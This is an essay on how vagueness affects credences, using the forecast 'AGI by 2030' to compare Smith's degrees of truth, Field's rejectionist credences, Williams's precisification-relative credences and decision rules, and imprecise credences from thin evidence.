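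### Where a figure such as 0.6 comes from

In *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2018) raises a more basic worry about degrees of truth. If someone claims that a sentence is true to degree 0.3, he asks where the 0.3 comes from. He doubts that we can solve the problem of vagueness by replacing a vague claim, such as "this coffee is sweet", with a range of precise ones, such as "'this coffee is sweet' is true to degree 0.8".

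Smith agrees that nothing settles the exact numbers. He thinks many ways of assigning degrees of truth to our sentences are acceptable, and there is no fact about which is correct. This avoids hidden degrees of truth, but it also seems to rule out the single credence he wanted. If every degree from 0.5 to 0.7 is acceptable for the borderline scenario, the forecaster's credence in "AGI by 2030" could be anything from 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45 to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55.

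Halpern suggests a way to get degrees of truth from people's behaviour. In his logic, claims are true or false relative to a person. "The coffee is sweet" is true relative to you if you would call it sweet once you knew exactly what was in the cup. Your answer may depend on your cut-off for sweetness, and even on how many cups you have already had. The claim's degree of truth is the share of people relative to whom it is true. Halpern expects this share to be close to 0 or 1 in most situations, because people couldn't communicate unless they largely agreed about such words.

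On this reading, the 0.6 means that 60% of people would call the borderline systems AGI if they knew everything about them. A survey could at least estimate that share. The definition doesn't count people who would say "AGI" only because an advertisement misled them about the systems' abilities.

Halpern's shares support the fuzzy rule for "not". If 60% of people would call the systems AGI and everyone has to answer yes or no, 40% would say they aren't AGI. But the shares don't support the minimum rule for "and". Suppose six out of ten people would call a system AGI, and five of the same ten would call a certain accident a catastrophe. The number who would accept both could be from one to five. The minimum rule gives five, which is correct only if everyone who accepts "catastrophe" also accepts "AGI".

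Nobody in the group would accept both "it is AGI" and "it is not AGI", so the contradiction gets a share of 0, and "it is AGI or it isn't" gets a share of 1. Shares of a population obey the probability axioms, and so does a weighted average of them. A forecaster who gets her 0.6 from Halpern's definition therefore has ordinary probabilities, including for compound claims.

It's less clear why his shares should determine what anyone believes. They depend on who is counted, and AI researchers may use "AGI" differently from everyone else. Even if the population is fixed, Cam could accept that 60% of people would call the systems AGI without becoming 60% confident that those people are right, just as a forecaster could think a panel too generous.

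*Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (2013) derives degrees of truth from uncertainty about meaning. As an invented example, suppose "young" means "aged 25 or under" with probability 0.4 and "aged 30 or under" with probability 0.6. If Mary is 28, "Mary is young" is true to degree 0.6, the probability that the right meaning includes her. The method is general, and it brings degrees of truth very close to the hidden-threshold rule, which treats the unsettled boundary as an unknown.

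### The same number for a single claim

For a single claim such as "AGI by 2030", Smith's formula and the hidden-threshold rule use the same arithmetic. Both multiply the forecaster's credence in each scenario by a second number and add up the results. In Smith's formula, the second number is how true the claim would be in that scenario. Under the hidden-threshold rule, it is the probability that the systems meet the hidden threshold for "AGI". If both numbers are 0.6 in the borderline scenario, both methods give 0.5. They also agree on "no AGI by 2030", because both subtract the second number from 1.

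The hidden-threshold rule and Smith's view give different numbers when a claim contains "and" or "or". Under the hidden-threshold rule, the systems are on one side of the line or the other wherever it falls, so "AGI and not AGI" gets 0 and "AGI or not AGI" gets 1. On Smith's view, the same two claims get 0.2 and 0.8.

The two methods can also disagree about claims that nobody would call contradictions. Suppose an accident will happen only in the borderline scenario, and the second number for "the accident is a catastrophe" is 0.5. Both methods give "there is a catastrophe" a credence of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For "there is AGI and a catastrophe", Smith takes the smaller of 0.6 and 0.5 and again gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the boundaries of the two words are unrelated, the hidden-threshold rule gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15.

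Smith's answer fits how people respond to Schiffer's two coins, where combining two borderline descriptions doesn't seem to add a second risk of being wrong. But it does much worse when two claims depend on the same boundary, because the minimum rule fails there as it did for Tek and Tim. If two systems are both borderline, Smith's answer makes "the weaker one is AGI and the stronger one isn't" partly true, whereas the hidden-threshold rule gives it 0.

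## Field's credences that add up to less than one

Under both the hidden-threshold rule and Smith's formula, the borderline scenario adds 0.3 to the forecaster's credence in "AGI by 2030" and 0.2 to her credence in its negation. Hartry Field's rule adds nothing to either, because he thinks people should believe a claim only to the degree that they think it is determinately true.

*Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* starts with an ordinary probability function P, which obeys all the axioms and also covers claims that contain the operator D ("it is determinate that"). It then defines a person's degree of belief in a claim A as

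Q(A) = P(DA).

In the three-scenario example, P assigns 0.2 to "there is determinately AGI" and 0.3 to "there is determinately no AGI". So Q(AGI) = 0.2 and Q(no AGI) = 0.3, which add up to 0.5. But "AGI or no AGI" is determinately true in all three scenarios, because wherever one draws the line, the systems fall on one side of it. Her credence in "AGI or no AGI" is therefore 1, and her credence in "AGI and no AGI" is 0.

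The forecaster keeps classical logic but gives up the probability axiom that, when two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. The forecaster can still be certain of penumbral connections, which are truths about how borderline cases relate. For example, "If the weaker system is AGI, so is the stronger one" gets a credence of 1 because it is true wherever we draw the line for AGI.

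Field treats P only as a device for calculating Q, not as a description of a second set of beliefs. Many different P functions give the same Q. In this example P(AGI) is 0.6, but any value from 0.2 to 0.7 could give the same Q.

Field's rule is that she should believe A only as far as DA is likely. Field also adopts the principle S4, on which whatever is determinate is determinately determinate. DA and DDA then have the same probability, so applying the rule again doesn't lower her credence in A any further.

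### Not knowing and having no answer

Field's rule separates the two forecasters who both say "50%". The one in the three-scenario example has credences of 0.2 in the claim and 0.3 in its negation, while the one who expects a clear case or a clear non-case has 0.5 in each. Her credences add up to 1 because she is sure there will be an answer but doesn't know what it is. Someone who was sure the systems would be borderline would have credences of 0 and 0.

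Field illustrates the difference with set theory. The standard axioms of mathematics don't settle how large the infinite set of real numbers is. A mathematician whose credences in a proposed answer and its negation add up to 1 may wonder which is right and look for evidence. If her credences add up to less than 1, she will think that talk of evidence is misguided and that both possibilities are worth developing. Field answers Williamson's puzzle in the same way. The forecaster can be certain that there is or isn't AGI while having a credence of only 0.5 that there is a determinate fact about which.

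A low credence in a claim no longer implies a high credence in its negation, so we have to look at both credences. For example, the forecaster has a credence of 0.2 in both "there is AGI" and "there is determinately AGI". This seems odd because the second claim is stronger, but her credences in their negations differ. She has a credence of 0.3 that there is no AGI and, if it is always clear which cases are borderline, 0.8 that there is not determinately AGI.

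### Belief functions

Credences like these already existed in Dempster-Shafer theory, which Glenn Shafer developed in the 1970s for reasons unrelated to vagueness. As Dietz explains in *Vagueness and the Conceptual Role of Definite Truth*, Shafer gives weights to sets of possibilities instead of single ones, and doesn't divide a set's weight among its members. The degree of belief in a claim is the total weight of the sets whose members all make the claim true.

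The forecaster puts a weight of 0.2 on the set containing only AGI, 0.3 on the set containing only no AGI, and 0.5 on the set containing both. The 0.5 counts towards "AGI or no AGI" but not towards either half alone. In general, belief functions satisfy

Q(A or B) ≥ Q(A) + Q(B) − Q(A and B),

where ordinary probability has an equals sign. Field proves that his credences satisfy this law and its extensions to more than two claims.

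Thin evidence can also produce credences that add up to less than 1. Someone with a range of probabilities for a claim might report only the lowest, and do the same for its negation. Field replies that these lowest values needn't obey Shafer's law. Suppose claim C has a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and an unrelated fair coin is about to be tossed. Let A be "the coin lands heads" and B be "the coin lands heads if and only if C is true". A and B each have a probability of exactly 0.5. The lowest probability of "A and B" is 0.1, so Shafer's law requires at least 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9 for "A or B". But the lowest probability of "A or B" is 0.7.

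This distinguishes Field's credences from one common model of thin evidence, but not from every such model. Shafer explained his weights by imagining a message in a randomly chosen code, where the weight on a set is the chance that the decoded message means only that the truth is somewhere in that set. The recipient is missing information, but her credences still obey Shafer's law. So we can't tell from the arithmetic whether a forecaster's credences add up to less than 1 because she lacks evidence or because she thinks there may be no answer.

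### The blurred edge of the borderline region

So far the example leaves out higher-order vagueness, which is the lack of a sharp line between clear and borderline cases. It may be unclear whether a system that can run a project for eleven months but not twelve is a clear case of AGI or a borderline one. The forecaster's 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 are therefore less precise than they look.

Field handles this by dividing the borderline cases into four kinds. Suppose P spreads the forecaster's 0.5 over them as follows (the figures are invented):

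| Kind of borderline case | Weight |
|---|---|
| Clearly borderline | 0.2 |
| Upper edge: clearly not a clear non-case, but unclear whether it is a clear case of AGI | 0.1 |
| Lower edge: clearly not a clear case of AGI, but unclear whether it is a clear non-case | 0.1 |
| Unclear at both edges | 0.1 |

Field calls the last kind "hopelessly indeterminate" and thinks it describes many real situations.

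The forecaster's credences in "AGI" and "no AGI" are still 0.2 and 0.3. But her credence that the systems will be borderline is now only 0.2, because she believes this, too, only to the degree that she thinks it determinately true. Her credences in the three scenarios therefore add up to 0.7. Her credence in "determinately AGI" is 0.2 and her credence in its negation is 0.6 (0.3 for the clear non-cases, 0.2 for the clearly borderline cases and 0.1 for the lower edge). These add up to 0.8, so she also allows that there may be no answer to whether the systems are a clear case of AGI.

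The division leaves two problems. One is that under S4, any system that is determinately AGI must also be determinately determinately AGI. *Indeterminacy and Triviality* gives the example of a row of roses that gradually changes from red to orange, where it seems natural to say that some rose is determinately red but not determinately determinately red. Field, following Williamson, replies that if D doesn't obey S4, one can define a stronger operator that does, namely "determinately, and determinately determinately, and so on without end".

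That may be too strong to be useful. Santorio and Williams note that in one of Williamson's models of higher-order vagueness, nothing passes an endless test of this kind, even if each step requires less than full determinacy. If that is right, the forecaster's credences in AGI and in no AGI would both be 0 from the start. Variants of the model avoid this result.

The other problem is that the model gives each of the four kinds an exact weight. Field accepts that "appropriate degree of belief" is itself vague, so there is no single right set of credences. Each legitimate choice of credences makes the phrase precise in a different way. This is reasonable, but it means we can't tell from the model how much the 0.2 could change before the choice stopped being legitimate.

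Higher-order vagueness affects the numbers on every account, but in different ways. Suppose the forecaster had counted some systems, with a total weight of 0.05, as clear cases of AGI, and now decides they belong at the top of the borderline region. Field's rule reduces her credence in AGI from 0.2 to 0.15. Under the hidden-threshold rule, these systems might still have a 0.98 chance of being above the line, so her credence would fall only from 0.5 to 0.499. Smith's formula gives the same small change if the claim is true to degree 0.98 in those cases. On Schiffer's account, her ordinary partial belief falls by 0.05, but her vagueness-related partial belief rises by 0.049. For supervaluationists who keep a separate credence for each precisification, the range of credences has no sharp ends, because it is unclear which precisifications are admissible.

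So Field's rule depends most on where the clear cases end, while the hidden-threshold rule and Smith's formula depend more on figures such as the 0.6, which are also hard to justify.

### Dietz's objections

Dietz asks why anyone should regard Q as a measure of belief. Field lists conditions that a genuine belief function should meet, but one of them requires the function to differ from P whenever a claim might be indeterminate. Dietz points out that this condition assumes what Field needed to show.

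People usually defend rules for credences by treating credences as fair prices for bets, and by that test the forecaster seems to do badly. She would charge 20 cents for a bet that pays $1 if there is AGI, and 30 cents for a bet that pays $1 if there isn't. If exactly one of them pays, she loses 50 cents whatever happens. Field could answer that bets on borderline cases are pointless, or that neither bet should pay in such a case, which would make her prices fair on average.

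Dietz replies that if betting is pointless, that shows at most that the standard argument for the probability axioms doesn't apply, and it doesn't support Field's rule. The same reasoning would also seem to apply to questions whose answers nobody can ever find. Field wants to treat borderline questions differently because they have no determinate answer. But he also accepts that the systems either are AGI or aren't, and Dietz doesn't see why it would then be pointless to wonder which.

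Another objection uses higher-order vagueness. Field says that a person regards a claim as indeterminate to the extent that her credences in it and its negation add up to less than 1. In the example with four kinds of borderline case, the shortfall is 0.5, but her credence that the systems will be borderline is only 0.2. In a more extreme example from Dietz, P gives all its weight to clearly borderline cases for one claim and to lower-edge cases for another. Her credence in each claim and in its negation is then 0, but her credence that the claim is indeterminate is 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

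A stronger logic, S5, would remove the mismatch. It adds the principle that whatever isn't determinate is determinately not determinate, so every borderline case would be clearly borderline. But this rules out higher-order vagueness, and Dietz thinks that drawback outweighs the benefit.

Field can fall back on the fact that a person's credences in a claim and its negation always add up to their credence that the claim is determinately true or determinately false. So the shortfall from one still measures how far the person is from believing that there is a determinate answer. Dietz considers using this to explain why inquiry is misguided, but objects that someone could have little confidence that a claim is determinate and no confidence that it is indeterminate. We have no reason to think that inquiry would be misguided for that person.

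### Zero credence in both sides

The most common complaint about Field's rule concerns someone who is certain that a case is borderline. Suppose the borderline scenario has come true and the systems are clearly borderline. Under Field's rule, the forecaster has credence 0 that they are AGI and credence 0 that they aren't. Williams (2010), in *Degree supervaluational logic*, calls this view rejectionism and contrasts it with the natural thought that credences in a central borderline case should be 50/50.

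Williams also notes that many people think our credence that Harry is bald should rise smoothly as he loses hair. On Field's rule, someone who could always tell which cases were clear would have a credence of 0 throughout the borderline region, then jump to 1 once he was clearly bald. If two men were both borderline tall, her credences also couldn't reflect a slightly stronger inclination to call the taller one tall, since both would be 0.

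The rule is more plausible for some kinds of indeterminacy than for others. Field uses an example from Robert Brandom in which an isolated community develops its own theory of complex numbers and calls the two square roots of −1 "/" and "\". We call them i and −i, but the two roots have the same mathematical properties, so nothing could settle which one "/" stands for. If we added "/" to our language, we could reasonably have a credence of 0 that "/" is i and a credence of 0 that it is −i, while being certain that it is one of them. But some philosophers think that claims about the future are also indeterminate. Santorio and Williams point out that a person who accepts this should still be uncertain whether she will catch her train this afternoon, rather than utterly reject the claim that she will.

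Nevertheless, they show that rejectionism is hard to avoid. They start from the principle, which they call Certainty, that anyone who is certain of a claim should also be certain that it is determinate. Suppose the forecaster learns for certain that there is AGI. By Certainty, she should then be certain that there is determinately AGI. On the usual theory of learning, if learning A would make a claim certain, that claim must already be at least as likely as A. So her credence in "determinately AGI" must have been at least as high as her credence in "AGI". If she was sure beforehand that the case was borderline, her credence in "determinately AGI" was 0, so her credence in "AGI" must have been 0 too.

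The hidden-threshold rule avoids this conclusion by violating Certainty. When a reliable informant told the forecaster only that AGI had arrived, she became certain of AGI but kept a credence of 0.6 that the best system was a borderline case. Santorio and Williams find Certainty hard to deny, partly because it would be strange to bet at any odds that Frida is tall while doubting that she is determinately tall. One could instead say that people can learn only determinate claims, but Bacon, among others, rejects this. Santorio and Williams treat the result as an unsolved puzzle, not a proof of rejectionism.

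Field's rule handles contradictions better than Smith's. Robert Williams's blog post *Paracompleteness and credences in contradictions* (2008) objects to giving "Jim is bald and not bald" the same credence as "this fair coin will land heads", as Smith's formula does when Jim is exactly half bald. Field gives the contradiction a credence of 0. In a later paper, *No fact of the matter*, Field also gives up the law of excluded middle. The forecaster could then have a credence of 0.5 in "AGI or no AGI", the sum of her 0.2 and 0.3. This removes the oddity of being certain that one of two things is true while having little credence in either, but it gives up the classical logic that the original rule was designed to keep.

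### Two numbers instead of one

A forecaster who follows Field's rule should report "0.2 that there will be AGI by 2030 and 0.3 that there won't". If she gives only the 0.2, readers will assume her credence that there won't be AGI is 0.8. Field also suggests an interval that runs from the credence in the claim to 1 minus the credence in its negation, which here is 0.2 to 0.7.

Her interval is easy to misread, because forecasters also use ranges when their evidence is thin. More evidence usually narrows such a range, but her interval would widen to 0 to 1 if she learned that the systems were clearly borderline. Santorio and Williams note that people commonly take an interval of 0 to 1 to express suspended judgement, whereas on a rejectionist reading it expresses the lowest possible confidence.

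The pair of numbers is safer. Readers who care only about clear cases of AGI can use the 0.2. Readers who want to partly count borderline systems can see that the pair adds up to 0.5 less than one, but they need her description of those systems to decide how much of that 0.5 to add to the 0.2.

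## A separate credence for each way of drawing the line

Field counts the borderline scenario towards neither "AGI by 2030" nor its negation. Williams (2011), in *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, argues that the scenario should count fully towards one of the two, though it is indeterminate which one.

Williams holds that every claim is either true or false, and that one way of making our words precise is the correct one, but that it is indeterminate which. Epistemicists would say "unknowable" instead of "indeterminate", and Williamson seems to have argued that views like this collapse into epistemicism. Williams replies that the two views lead to different credences and different choices.

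Suppose there are only two precisifications of everything people say. John believes exactly what is true on one, and Paul believes exactly what is true on the other. It is then definitely true that one of the two men is right about everything, but indeterminate which. Likewise, each precisification comes with its own set of credences, and one of these sets is correct, but it is indeterminate which.

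### The patch in the bag

A bag contains a patch of colour that you can't see. You think it is equally likely to be clearly red or a particular shade on the border between red and orange. How confident should you be that it is red?

If the line for "red" includes the borderline shade, the patch is red in both possibilities, so your credence should be 1. If the line excludes it, the patch is red in only one possibility, so your credence should be 0.5. Someone who was unsure where the line falls, and gave each option even odds, would arrive at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Williams says that 0.75 is definitely wrong, because it isn't the right credence on either line.

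The difference affects what people would do. Suppose you want a red patch, and someone offers to swap the bag for a lottery ticket whose prize is a clearly red patch. With a credence of 1, you should refuse any ticket that might lose. With a credence of 0.5, you should accept any ticket with more than a 50% chance of winning. With a credence of 0.75, you would refuse a 60% ticket and accept an 80% ticket. Exactly one of those two choices is a mistake wherever the line falls. Accepting the 80% ticket is a mistake if the borderline shade is red, and refusing the 60% ticket is a mistake if it isn't.

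In the three-scenario example, a line for "AGI" is low if it counts the borderline systems as AGI and high if it doesn't. The forecaster's credence in "AGI by 2030" should be 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 on a low line and 0.2 on a high one. It should never be 0.5, which is what she gets by averaging over thresholds. Her credence in "no AGI by 2030" should be 0.3 on a low line and 0.8 on a high one. She must take both credences from the same line. They then add up to 1 and satisfy the other probability axioms.

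An indeterminate claim can have the same credence however the line is drawn. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, imagines a word, "hails", that is indeterminate between "heads" and "tails". The right credence that a fair coin will land hails is 0.5 on either meaning.

The ban on compromise also rules out less when borderline systems differ in strength. The three-scenario example permits only two credences, 0.2 and 0.7, because it treats all the borderline systems alike. If the 0.5 is split equally between stronger and weaker borderline systems, a line between them gives 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45, which is then permissible too. With enough gradations, almost every figure from 0.2 to 0.7 is the correct credence for some way of drawing the line. The forecaster could then report 0.5 without breaking Williams's rule, as long as she also based her other credences on the line that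 gives 0.5.

A blog post, *Indeterminacy of representation and representation of indeterminacy*, gives another reason not to average a set of credences, which is that the averages "evolve in mysterious ways" as evidence comes in. Suppose a reliable informant tells the forecaster only that AGI has arrived by 2030. On a low line, her credence in the borderline scenario rises to 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. On a high line, it falls to 0. If she gives the low line a weight of 0.6, the average of these updated credences is about 0.43. But if she averages before hearing the news and then updates, she gets 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Someone who treats the line as an unknown can explain the gap, since the news also makes a low line more likely, but anyone who thinks there is nothing to find out about the line has no obvious reason to change the weights.

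### The miners

Williams uses a well-known puzzle to show how indeterminacy differs from ordinary uncertainty. A flood is coming, and ten miners are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B, but you don't know which. You can block one shaft, which saves anyone inside it but sends all the water into the other. If you block neither, one miner will drown.

| | Deaths if they are in A | Deaths if they are in B | Expected deaths at even odds |
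|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |

You should obviously do nothing, even though that isn't the best act if the miners are in A or if they are in B. So under ordinary uncertainty, you can't infer that an act is wrong from the fact that it would be wrong in every possibility. Williams calls this faulty inference negative dominance. It can fail whenever a person is unsure between two possibilities. If their probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, for example, an act worth 0.9 in both is better than an act worth 1 in either one and 0 in the other.

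He thinks the inference is valid when the possibilities are ways of drawing a line. People ought to do what has the highest expected value given the correct credences, and some precisification supplies those credences. If no precisification makes an act the best, then the act is definitely not what people ought to do.

Williams's main practical example is a patient on the border between life and death. Doctors can choose an excellent but very expensive treatment, a cheap but less effective one, or no treatment. If they simply don't know whether the patient is alive, the cheap treatment may be a sensible compromise. But if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, Williams thinks the compromise is forbidden. The expensive treatment is best if the patient counts as alive, no treatment is best if the patient counts as dead, and the cheap one is best in neither case.

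This conclusion is hard to accept, but it depends on what the doctors value. Suppose they care about how much the patient can still feel or recover, which is a matter of degree, and they know how much that is. The cheap treatment could then be best wherever the line for "alive" falls, and Williams's theory would allow it. Similarly, a government deciding how closely to supervise a borderline AI system would normally care about what the system can do, and light supervision might suit those abilities whether or not the system counts as AGI. Williams's theory rules out compromise only when the value of the options depends on the vague matter itself.

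Williams also describes a case where his principles would give terrible advice. Some philosophers think that claims about the future are indeterminate. On their view, if the miners won't enter a shaft for another half an hour, it is indeterminate which one they will be in, so Williams's principles would imply that doing nothing is definitely wrong. He concludes that the openness of the future can't be the kind of indeterminacy his theory describes. His theory therefore suits "AGI by 2030" only if the forecaster's doubt about which scenario will happen is ordinary uncertainty and only the word "AGI" is indeterminate.

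### Choosing when nothing settles the line

Williams borrows an imaginary machine, the Cabinet, from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen to work out how people should act on such credences. A man called Alpha goes in and a man called Omega comes out, so altered that it is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Alpha is completely selfish. Before he goes in, a broker offers him a deal in which he pays about $100 now and Omega receives thousands. If Alpha declines, he will spend the money on a party.

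Williams gives Alpha's life up to the Cabinet a value of −100, and adds 100 for extra years of life, 100 for riches and 10 for the party. If Alpha is not Omega, he gets neither the years nor the riches.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

If the machine instead had a 50% chance of destroying Alpha and replacing him with someone else, the expected value would be 0 for investing and −40 for rejecting, so Alpha should invest. When it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega, there are no odds for weighting the columns. Investing is best on the precisifications where Alpha is Omega, and rejecting is best on the others.

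Suppose the broker makes many copies of Alpha the same offer, varying only the prize. They might all invest whatever the prize, all reject, or all invest only when the prize is above some threshold. Or some might invest and others reject even when the prize is the same. Williams defends this last pattern, mainly by elimination, though he doesn't claim to have proved it. If Alpha always invests, he acts as though Omega's welfare is his own, which in effect treats indeterminate survival as survival, while always rejecting treats it as death. A fixed threshold makes sense for epistemicists and degree theorists, but Williams rejects both views.

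He considers two rules that would make the pattern rational. Under Caprice, a person may do anything that is best on at least one precisification. But this allows Alpha to pick a favourite precisification and always stick to it, so it doesn't explain why copies of Alpha would differ. Under Randomize, Alpha must choose at random, with the chance of each act equal to the share of precisifications on which it is best.

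If 60% of the precisifications of "AGI" set a low line, a forecaster who follows Randomize has a 60% chance of acting on a credence of 0.7 and a 40% chance of acting on a credence of 0.2. If a thousand forecasters who shared her view of the three scenarios did the same, about 600 would use 0.7 and about 400 would use 0.2. Their average credence would be about 0.5, which none of them should have.

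Randomize also plausibly explains what happens when someone judges a long row of colour patches in order, from red to orange. Suppose there are 99 borderline patches and 100 equally weighted places for the line. Someone who sees only the 91st patch has a 9% chance of calling it red. But once she has called the first 90 red, only ten places for the line are left, and the 91st patch is red on nine of them, so she has a 90% chance of calling it red. This fits the pressure people feel to give the next patch the same answer as the last. It fits less well with the fact, which Williams acknowledges, that people who finally switch to "not red" often go back and change their last few answers.

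### Sequences of choices

The two rules can give bad results when one choice follows another. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers to cancel the deal and return half the money, which is enough for a mediocre party worth 5. If Alpha accepts, he gets +5 if he is Omega and −95 if he isn't. If he refuses, he gets +100 if he is Omega and −100 if he isn't. Accepting is best on the precisifications where he is not Omega, so Caprice allows it. But if he had rejected the deal at the start, he would have had +10 if he is Omega and −90 if he isn't. Investing and then cancelling therefore leaves him 5 worse off than never investing, wherever the line falls. If he chooses at random each time, with even and independent odds, he will do this in a quarter of cases.

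Williams repairs the rules by having Alpha rule out, each time he acts, the precisifications on which that act wasn't best. Alpha uses only the remaining ones for later choices. Once he has invested, the only precisifications left are those on which he is Omega, so he must refuse the refund.

Adam Elga, a philosopher who commented on an early version of the paper, found a problem with this repair. Suppose the broker offers Alpha a few dollars, worth 1, to wait five minutes before he chooses. Waiting keeps all his options open, but Alpha knows that he will choose at random later. If he is Omega, waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56, while investing now is worth 100. If he isn't Omega, waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × −100 + 0.5 × −90 + 1 = −94, while rejecting now is worth −90. So waiting is definitely wrong, and the rules forbid it. Yet the best plan on every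 precisification starts with waiting. If he is Omega, waiting and then investing would give him 101, and if he isn't, waiting and then rejecting would give him −89.

Alpha could decide now what he will do in five minutes. This solves the simple case, but Elga's puzzle returns if the later offer depends on some unlikely event, such as a vote at the United Nations, because nobody can plan for every such event. Even without a full plan, a person could take each step only if it belongs to the best complete plan on some precisification. Williams thinks this is workable, though we could then no longer explain a choice in the usual way, by what the person currently believes and wants.

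He is most attracted to an answer he calls mind-making, in which Alpha assumes that he will be rational in five minutes. On precisifications where Alpha is Omega, investing will be rational, so Alpha should be certain that he will invest, and waiting is worth 101. On the others, Alpha should be certain that he will reject, and waiting is worth −89. Waiting is now best on every precisification.

The drawback is that Alpha's credences no longer match chances that he knows. On every precisification, he is certain about what he will do, though he knows it is a matter of chance. And when he invests, he comes to believe that he is Omega. Williams presents this as learning from evidence, because if Alpha acts rationally and has invested, he must be Omega. But Alpha invested at random, so his action is very weak evidence about who he is. Williams accepts that Alpha makes up his mind on arbitrary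 grounds, but he doesn't want the rest of the theory to depend on mind-making.

On any of these answers, choosing at random is different from choosing to flip a coin. If Alpha lets a coin decide, and gets the same small bonus for doing so, his expected value is 56 or −94, the same as when waiting looked like a mistake. No assumption about his future rationality can raise those figures, because the coin will make the choice. So Alpha should wait and never flip, although waiting and flipping lead to the same outcomes with the same chances. Williams finds this puzzling but sees no argument that it's wrong.

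Sarah Moss, another critic of his theory, drops the requirement that choices at different times fit together. On her time-slice view, whether a choice is rational depends only on the person's state of mind when making it. If Alpha invests, remains undecided about who he is, and then accepts the refund, he has lost money without being irrational at any moment. This avoids the scoreboard and the arbitrary change of belief, but it means Alpha can't criticise himself for a loss he could have foreseen. He will find that harder to accept if he knew from the start that the broker would come back.

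### Indeterminate belief

In all these cases, Alpha and the forecaster have to choose one side. David Barnett thinks that when a claim is borderline, it should also be indeterminate whether you believe it. He starts from the rule that if something seems to be so, you should believe it. It is unclear whether a borderline red patch seems red, so for you to clearly follow the rule, it would have to be unclear whether you believe the patch is red.

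Williams makes several objections:

- It's hard to know what being in such a state would involve, or how a person in it would behave.
- The belief would have to match the patch exactly, so that you believe it is red on all and only the precisifications where it is red. It is a mystery how anyone could keep the state of their head in step with the colour of a patch in this way.
- You can't indeterminately take a patch. If you want red things, you must either take it or leave it, and neither clearly matches what you believe.
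- Whatever you do, you should be willing to say that you acted rationally, but on Barnett's view it would be wrong to say so outright.

The demand for an exact match is the most serious of these. The worry about behaviour is weaker because, as Dorr noted, people do say "sort of" when asked whether they believe a borderline claim. A forecaster could similarly say there is no settled fact about whether her credence in "AGI by 2030" is 0.7 or 0.2. Philosophers have said much the same about people with little evidence.

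### Ranges that come from thin evidence

*Vague Credence* (Lyon, 2015) describes an urn with 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the other 70 are red or blue in unknown proportions. If someone draws a ball at random, your credence that it is black should be 0.3. Your credence that it is blue should be between 0 and 0.7, but the evidence doesn't favour any number in that range. Some philosophers say you may pick any number in the range. Others, including Isaac Levi, say your credence should be imprecise and cover the whole range.

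If every ball is clearly one colour, the claim "the ball is blue" has no borderline cases, and the range comes entirely from missing information. If a trusted friend tells you that there are between 30 and 60 blue balls, the range shrinks to 0.3 to 0.6, and if you see the ball, it shrinks to a single number. But no discovery about a borderline AI system would settle whether it is AGI.

The two kinds of range also differ in whether they must include the numbers in the middle. Levi requires a set of credences to include every average of its members, so the set has no gaps. Williams thinks it would be completely ad hoc to require this of credences that differ because of indeterminacy, and his ban on compromise depends on leaving the averages out. Suppose you have no idea where the miners are, so your set of credences that they are in shaft A includes every number from 0 to 1. Doing nothing is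 permissible because it is best at 0.5. If the set contained only 0 and 1, doing nothing would be forbidden because it is best at neither.

Elga, who raised the puzzle about waiting, also has a well-known argument against imprecise credences. Someone offers you two bets on a claim H, one after the other. Bet A pays $15 if H is true and costs you $10 if it is false. Bet B pays $15 if H is false and costs you $10 if it is true. Taking both guarantees you $5. Bet A is worth taking if your credence in H is above 0.4, and bet B is worth taking if it is below 0.6. If your credence ranges from below 0.4 to above 0.6, a permissive rule like Caprice lets you refuse both bets and miss out on a certain $5. You could add a rule against refusing both, but then refusing bet A would oblige you to accept bet B, which you could otherwise refuse, even though your beliefs about H and the terms of bet B are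 the same either way.

Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, replies that "your credence" is a vague phrase. Some exact number is your credence in H, but it is indeterminate which. If you refuse both bets, you have definitely made one foolish choice, but it is indeterminate which. Refusing bet A also doesn't commit you to taking bet B. On the ways of making the phrase precise that put your credence above 0.6, refusing A was the foolish choice, and taking B would make things worse. So the earlier refusal doesn't change what you ought to do about bet B, though it is indeterminate what that is. Roberts admits that on this view it is sometimes indeterminate what rationality requires.

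Mahtani (2019), in *Vagueness and imprecise credence*, also treats "credence" as a vague word and applies supervaluationism to sentences that contain it. She argues that this makes it simpler to compare the beliefs of two people, or of one person at different times. It also allows for higher-order vagueness. An interval from 0.3 to 0.6 has sharp ends, but few people could say why theirs stops at 0.6 and not 0.61. Lyon compares our credences to clouds, which have neither an exact edge nor an exact position, and regards intervals as useful but imperfect models of them.

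Roberts and Mahtani use the theory of vagueness to describe a person's state of mind rather than the claim she is unsure about, which can be as precise as the claim about the urn.

AI forecasts can have the same problem as the urn. In the debate over *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025, one participant argued that credences about unprecedented events should be intervals, with wider intervals where there is less precedent. Intuitions are only as reliable as the process that produces them, and forecasters of AGI get very little feedback to correct theirs. Good results on other questions show at most that people can forecast some things with some precision. An opponent complained that someone who won't give a median isn't offering a probability. This argument is about evidence, and it would apply equally to a sharp claim, such as that an AI system will pass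 a particular test by a particular date.

### What "20 to 70%" could mean

Suppose two forecasters, Vera and Thea, each say that the chance of AGI by 2030 is "20 to 70%". Vera has the credences in the three-scenario example and reports a range because she doesn't know whether to count the borderline scenario. Thea uses a sharp definition, on which a system is AGI if it scores at least 80 on an agreed test. Her range reflects her view that the evidence doesn't support anything more exact.

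| | Vera | Thea |
|---|---|---|
| Where the range comes from | The word "AGI" | Thin evidence |
| Is 45% an acceptable credence? | No, if all the borderline systems are alike | Yes |
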